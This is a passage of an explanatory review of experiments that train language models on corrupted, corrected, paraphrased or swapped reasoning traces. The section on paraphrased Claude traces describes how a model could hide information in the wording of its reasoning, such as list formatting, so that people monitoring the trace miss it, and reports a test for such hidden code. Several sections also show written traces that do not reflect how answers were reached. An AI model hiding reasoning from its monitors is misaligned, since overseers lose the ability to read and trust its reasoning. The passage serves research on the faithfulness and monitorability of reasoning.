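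In a fifth of the training traces, researchers replaced each of one to four steps with a wrong step, followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models were trained to write the admission and the correction but not the mistake. This raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 percentage points. On sudoku, two models improved by about 10 points and the third didn't improve.

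To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut traces right after the first mistake and had the trained models continue. The mistakes came either from the program that had produced the training errors or from a version of the same model trained only on correct traces.

| Model and task | Planted mistakes noticed | Model's mistakes noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
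| Qwen 2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |

On multiplication problems, Qwen corrected 99% of planted mistakes but only 40% of its own. Sometimes it wrote that a step was wrong and then repeated the same step.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the planted mistakes were simply of the wrong kind by generating 10,000 of them at each of 100 points where a model had gone wrong in multiplication. For all three models, these included the model's exact mistake more than 95% of the time. They conclude that the difference comes from the context of a mistake rather than its kind. The same is probably true of Phan's tests. The program places its mistakes at random, often on steps the model can do, whereas a model that gets a step wrong may well get it wrong again when it checks.

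This is probably only part of the explanation. Checking a sudoku move is much easier than finding one, yet Qwen detected only 8% of the sudoku mistakes. The models were also very small, so larger ones might generalize better from planted mistakes.

Wu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning works better because the model practises on its own mistakes. However, *DenoiseRL* (2026) started reinforcement learning from wrong partial traces and got better results overall with traces from a weaker model than with the model's own errors or random noise. The model still writes the corrections itself in reinforcement learning, so whether it wrote the corrections may matter more than whether it made the mistakes. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) applies a similar idea without reinforcement learning, by training a model on new, correct continuations of its own failed attempts.

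A model that improves after training on corrections hasn't necessarily learned to correct itself. *First Try Matters* (2025) collected two Qwen3-8B solutions to each of 6,000 problems. In one, the model changed a wrong answer to the right one, and in the other, it only confirmed an answer that was already right. Models trained on the first kind did no better than models trained on the second. Training on more reflection mainly improved models' first answers.

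Examples of backtracking may still help prepare a model for reinforcement learning, at least on hard problems. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), Qwen2.5-3B solved 28.9% of sudoku puzzles when its initial examples contained five backtracks, and 14.4% when they contained none. One backtrack worked best on Countdown, an easier game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target.

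### Learning from random digits

Other experiments damage the training traces without correcting them. Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. The table gives the average accuracy on four sets of math problems.

| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the model before fine-tuning) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
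| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |

Corrupting 70% of the digits in the training traces lowered the score by only 4.3 points, even though the traces then contained lines like "1 + 1 = 3". Li and colleagues conclude that models learn the structure of reasoning from these traces and that the content of each step has little effect.

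The loss looks larger when compared with what the training achieved. Correct traces raised accuracy by 9.6 points, so the random digits eliminated nearly half of the gain. The collapse at 100% also shows that content matters, and a simple calculation suggests why it comes so suddenly. If a share r of the digits is replaced with random digits from 0 to 9, one replacement in ten will be right by chance. At any position, the probabilities of the right digit and of each wrong one are

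$$p_{\text{right}} = 1 - r + \frac{r}{10}, \qquad p_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{r}{10}$$

With r = 0.7, the right digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit 7% of the time. The right digit is still by far the most common, so a model that already knows some arithmetic can learn to write it. With r = 1, all ten digits are equally common, and the model learns to write numbers at random. The calculation is idealized because it ignores damage to the earlier digits that a model would use to work out the next one. But it shows how a model can learn from very noisy traces and still depend on the numbers it writes after training.

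Some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. Two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 problems, and removing a fifth of the sentences with words such as "wait" lowered scores slightly more than removing all of them. Removing all of them lowered scores by only 3.3 points, which suggests that a model can learn to reason at length without many written expressions of doubt, but doesn't show that a model that has learned to use them could do without them.

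The result for wrong answers can also be explained simply, since a trace that ends in a wrong answer may contain mostly sound steps. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that such traces, written by a stronger model, could be better training material than correct solutions written by people. It attributes this partly to their style, which is closer to what the trained model would write.

### Paraphrased traces from Claude

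Lanham and colleagues paraphrased traces at test time to check for information hidden in the wording, and researchers can do the same with training traces. In principle, a model could record one fact by using a bulleted list and another by using a numbered list, then use this information later, and people who monitor the trace would miss it.

One experiment looked for this kind of hidden code in 10,000 correct math traces by an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased the traces. The base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very close accuracy on MATH whether it was trained on the paraphrases or the original traces. Paraphrasing also made little difference in weaker base models.

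Two controls suggest that the content of the traces mattered. The base model did poorly when it was trained to answer after an empty trace or after counting from 1 to 3,000. In a smaller model, deleting 5% of the words from the training traces lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more.

At most, this result shows that a model can reach this accuracy on MATH by using the ordinary meaning of its reasoning. That makes it less likely that the original model needed a hidden code, but it could still have used one. The newly trained model wrote its own traces and could have solved the problems differently from the original. A paraphrase might also preserve part of a code, and a model might have more use for one on harder problems.

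The result is compatible with von Recum's tests, in which paraphrasing harmed traces in progress. A model can learn to reason in a new style, but it may do worse if someone changes the style halfway through.

The paraphrases also show that a model can copy expressions of doubt without learning to judge when its reasoning is wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes paraphrased a remark about overcomplicating a problem as "This is wrong." A model trained on such paraphrases then wrote "This is wrong" after several correct lines of trigonometry.

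### Traces that belong to another problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and trained models on traces that had nothing to do with the problem. The task was to find a path through a 30 × 30 maze. The correct traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores next the cell n with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

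where g is the number of steps from the start to the cell and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance from the cell to the goal. A program can check every line of such a trace.

The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch, some on solutions alone, some on solutions with correct traces, and some on solutions with traces from other mazes. In an appendix, they repeated the experiment by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, which was already pretrained on ordinary text. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved, both for mazes like those in training and for a less familiar kind with longer corridors.

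| Training examples | Small model, familiar mazes | Small model, long corridors | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, long corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| With correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| With swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 98.0 | 76.6 |

The small models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given. They still did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and far better than those trained on solutions alone. In separate runs on mazes with loops, they solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2%. This is the clearest case of a model's answers not depending on how its trace describes the problem.

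The best evidence that a trace's content can matter comes from Qwen3-8B. The model could solve the familiar mazes without any trace, so its high score on them with swapped traces doesn't show whether content matters. On mazes with long corridors, where it had room to improve, correct traces raised accuracy by 21 points and swapped ones slightly lowered it. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the others, but the difference suggests that this model benefited from useful content.

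It is also unclear why swapped traces helped the small models so much. The extra tokens may have given them more room to compute, as filler tokens do for some recent models. Training on search traces may also have taught them how neighbouring cells are related, which they could use when writing the path. Deleting the trace at test time could distinguish these explanations. If accuracy stayed high, the benefit would have come from training.

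The consistency of the training traces also seems to matter. Models trained with only some traces swapped did worse than models trained with all correct or all swapped traces. Perhaps a model can learn either to use its trace or to ignore it, but has trouble when the trace is only sometimes reliable.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) extends the result to school-level math. Models trained on swapped traces solved 82% of familiar problems without ever writing a valid trace. A model trained on correct traces also wrote invalid ones on harder, unfamiliar problems, including for 31.6% of those it answered correctly. These cases resemble silent recovery, although no one planted an error. According to the study, a model may still do useful reasoning internally when its written trace is invalid.

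### Reinforcement learning after wrong examples

Developers often train a model on example traces, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then apply reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested how much the quality of the examples matters, using GSM8K and the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B.

Misra and colleagues first sorted the model's own mistakes into six kinds, such as using the wrong operator or forgetting a step. A program then put these mistakes into correct traces and carried their effects through the remaining steps. They varied the kind of mistake, its position, the share of damaged examples, and whether the final answer matched the working. This produced 361 training sets, including one undamaged version.

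A problem counted as solved if at least one of two attempts was correct. After fine-tuning alone, average accuracy was 43.61% with undamaged examples and 13.80% when every example was damaged. After reinforcement learning on the original GSM8K problems, average accuracy was about 60% whatever the share of damaged examples, and even the worst training set led to accuracy only 1.83 points below that of the undamaged one.

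They then replaced the word problems with a few very short examples, some of them nonsense, such as one that gives 655 + 115 as 26.

| Examples before reinforcement learning | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Undamaged GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| Eight short sums, correct | 60.93% |
| Eight short sums, wrong | 69.30% |

Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of a trace from the examples and the reasoning itself through reinforcement learning. The claim about the examples is well supported, since a model can hardly learn to solve word problems from eight wrong sums. It is also unlikely to learn more from eight wrong sums than from eight correct ones, so the 8-point gap between the two may be due to chance in training.

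The second half is more doubtful because the model could probably already solve many of the problems. With 32 attempts at each problem, the model trained by reinforcement learning without any examples reached 80.1%, less than 10 points below the other versions. The scoring program also accepted answers only in an exact format, and the model formatted its traces poorly if it had seen no examples. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made the model more reliable at using an ability that it had acquired in pretraining and that damaged examples could hide without erasing.

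"Restores" here also doesn't refer to recovery within a trace, because nobody altered the model's reasoning at test time. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model would notice a planted 94. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer doesn't necessarily make the steps more accurate. In one of the maze experiments, it raised the accuracy of a model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.
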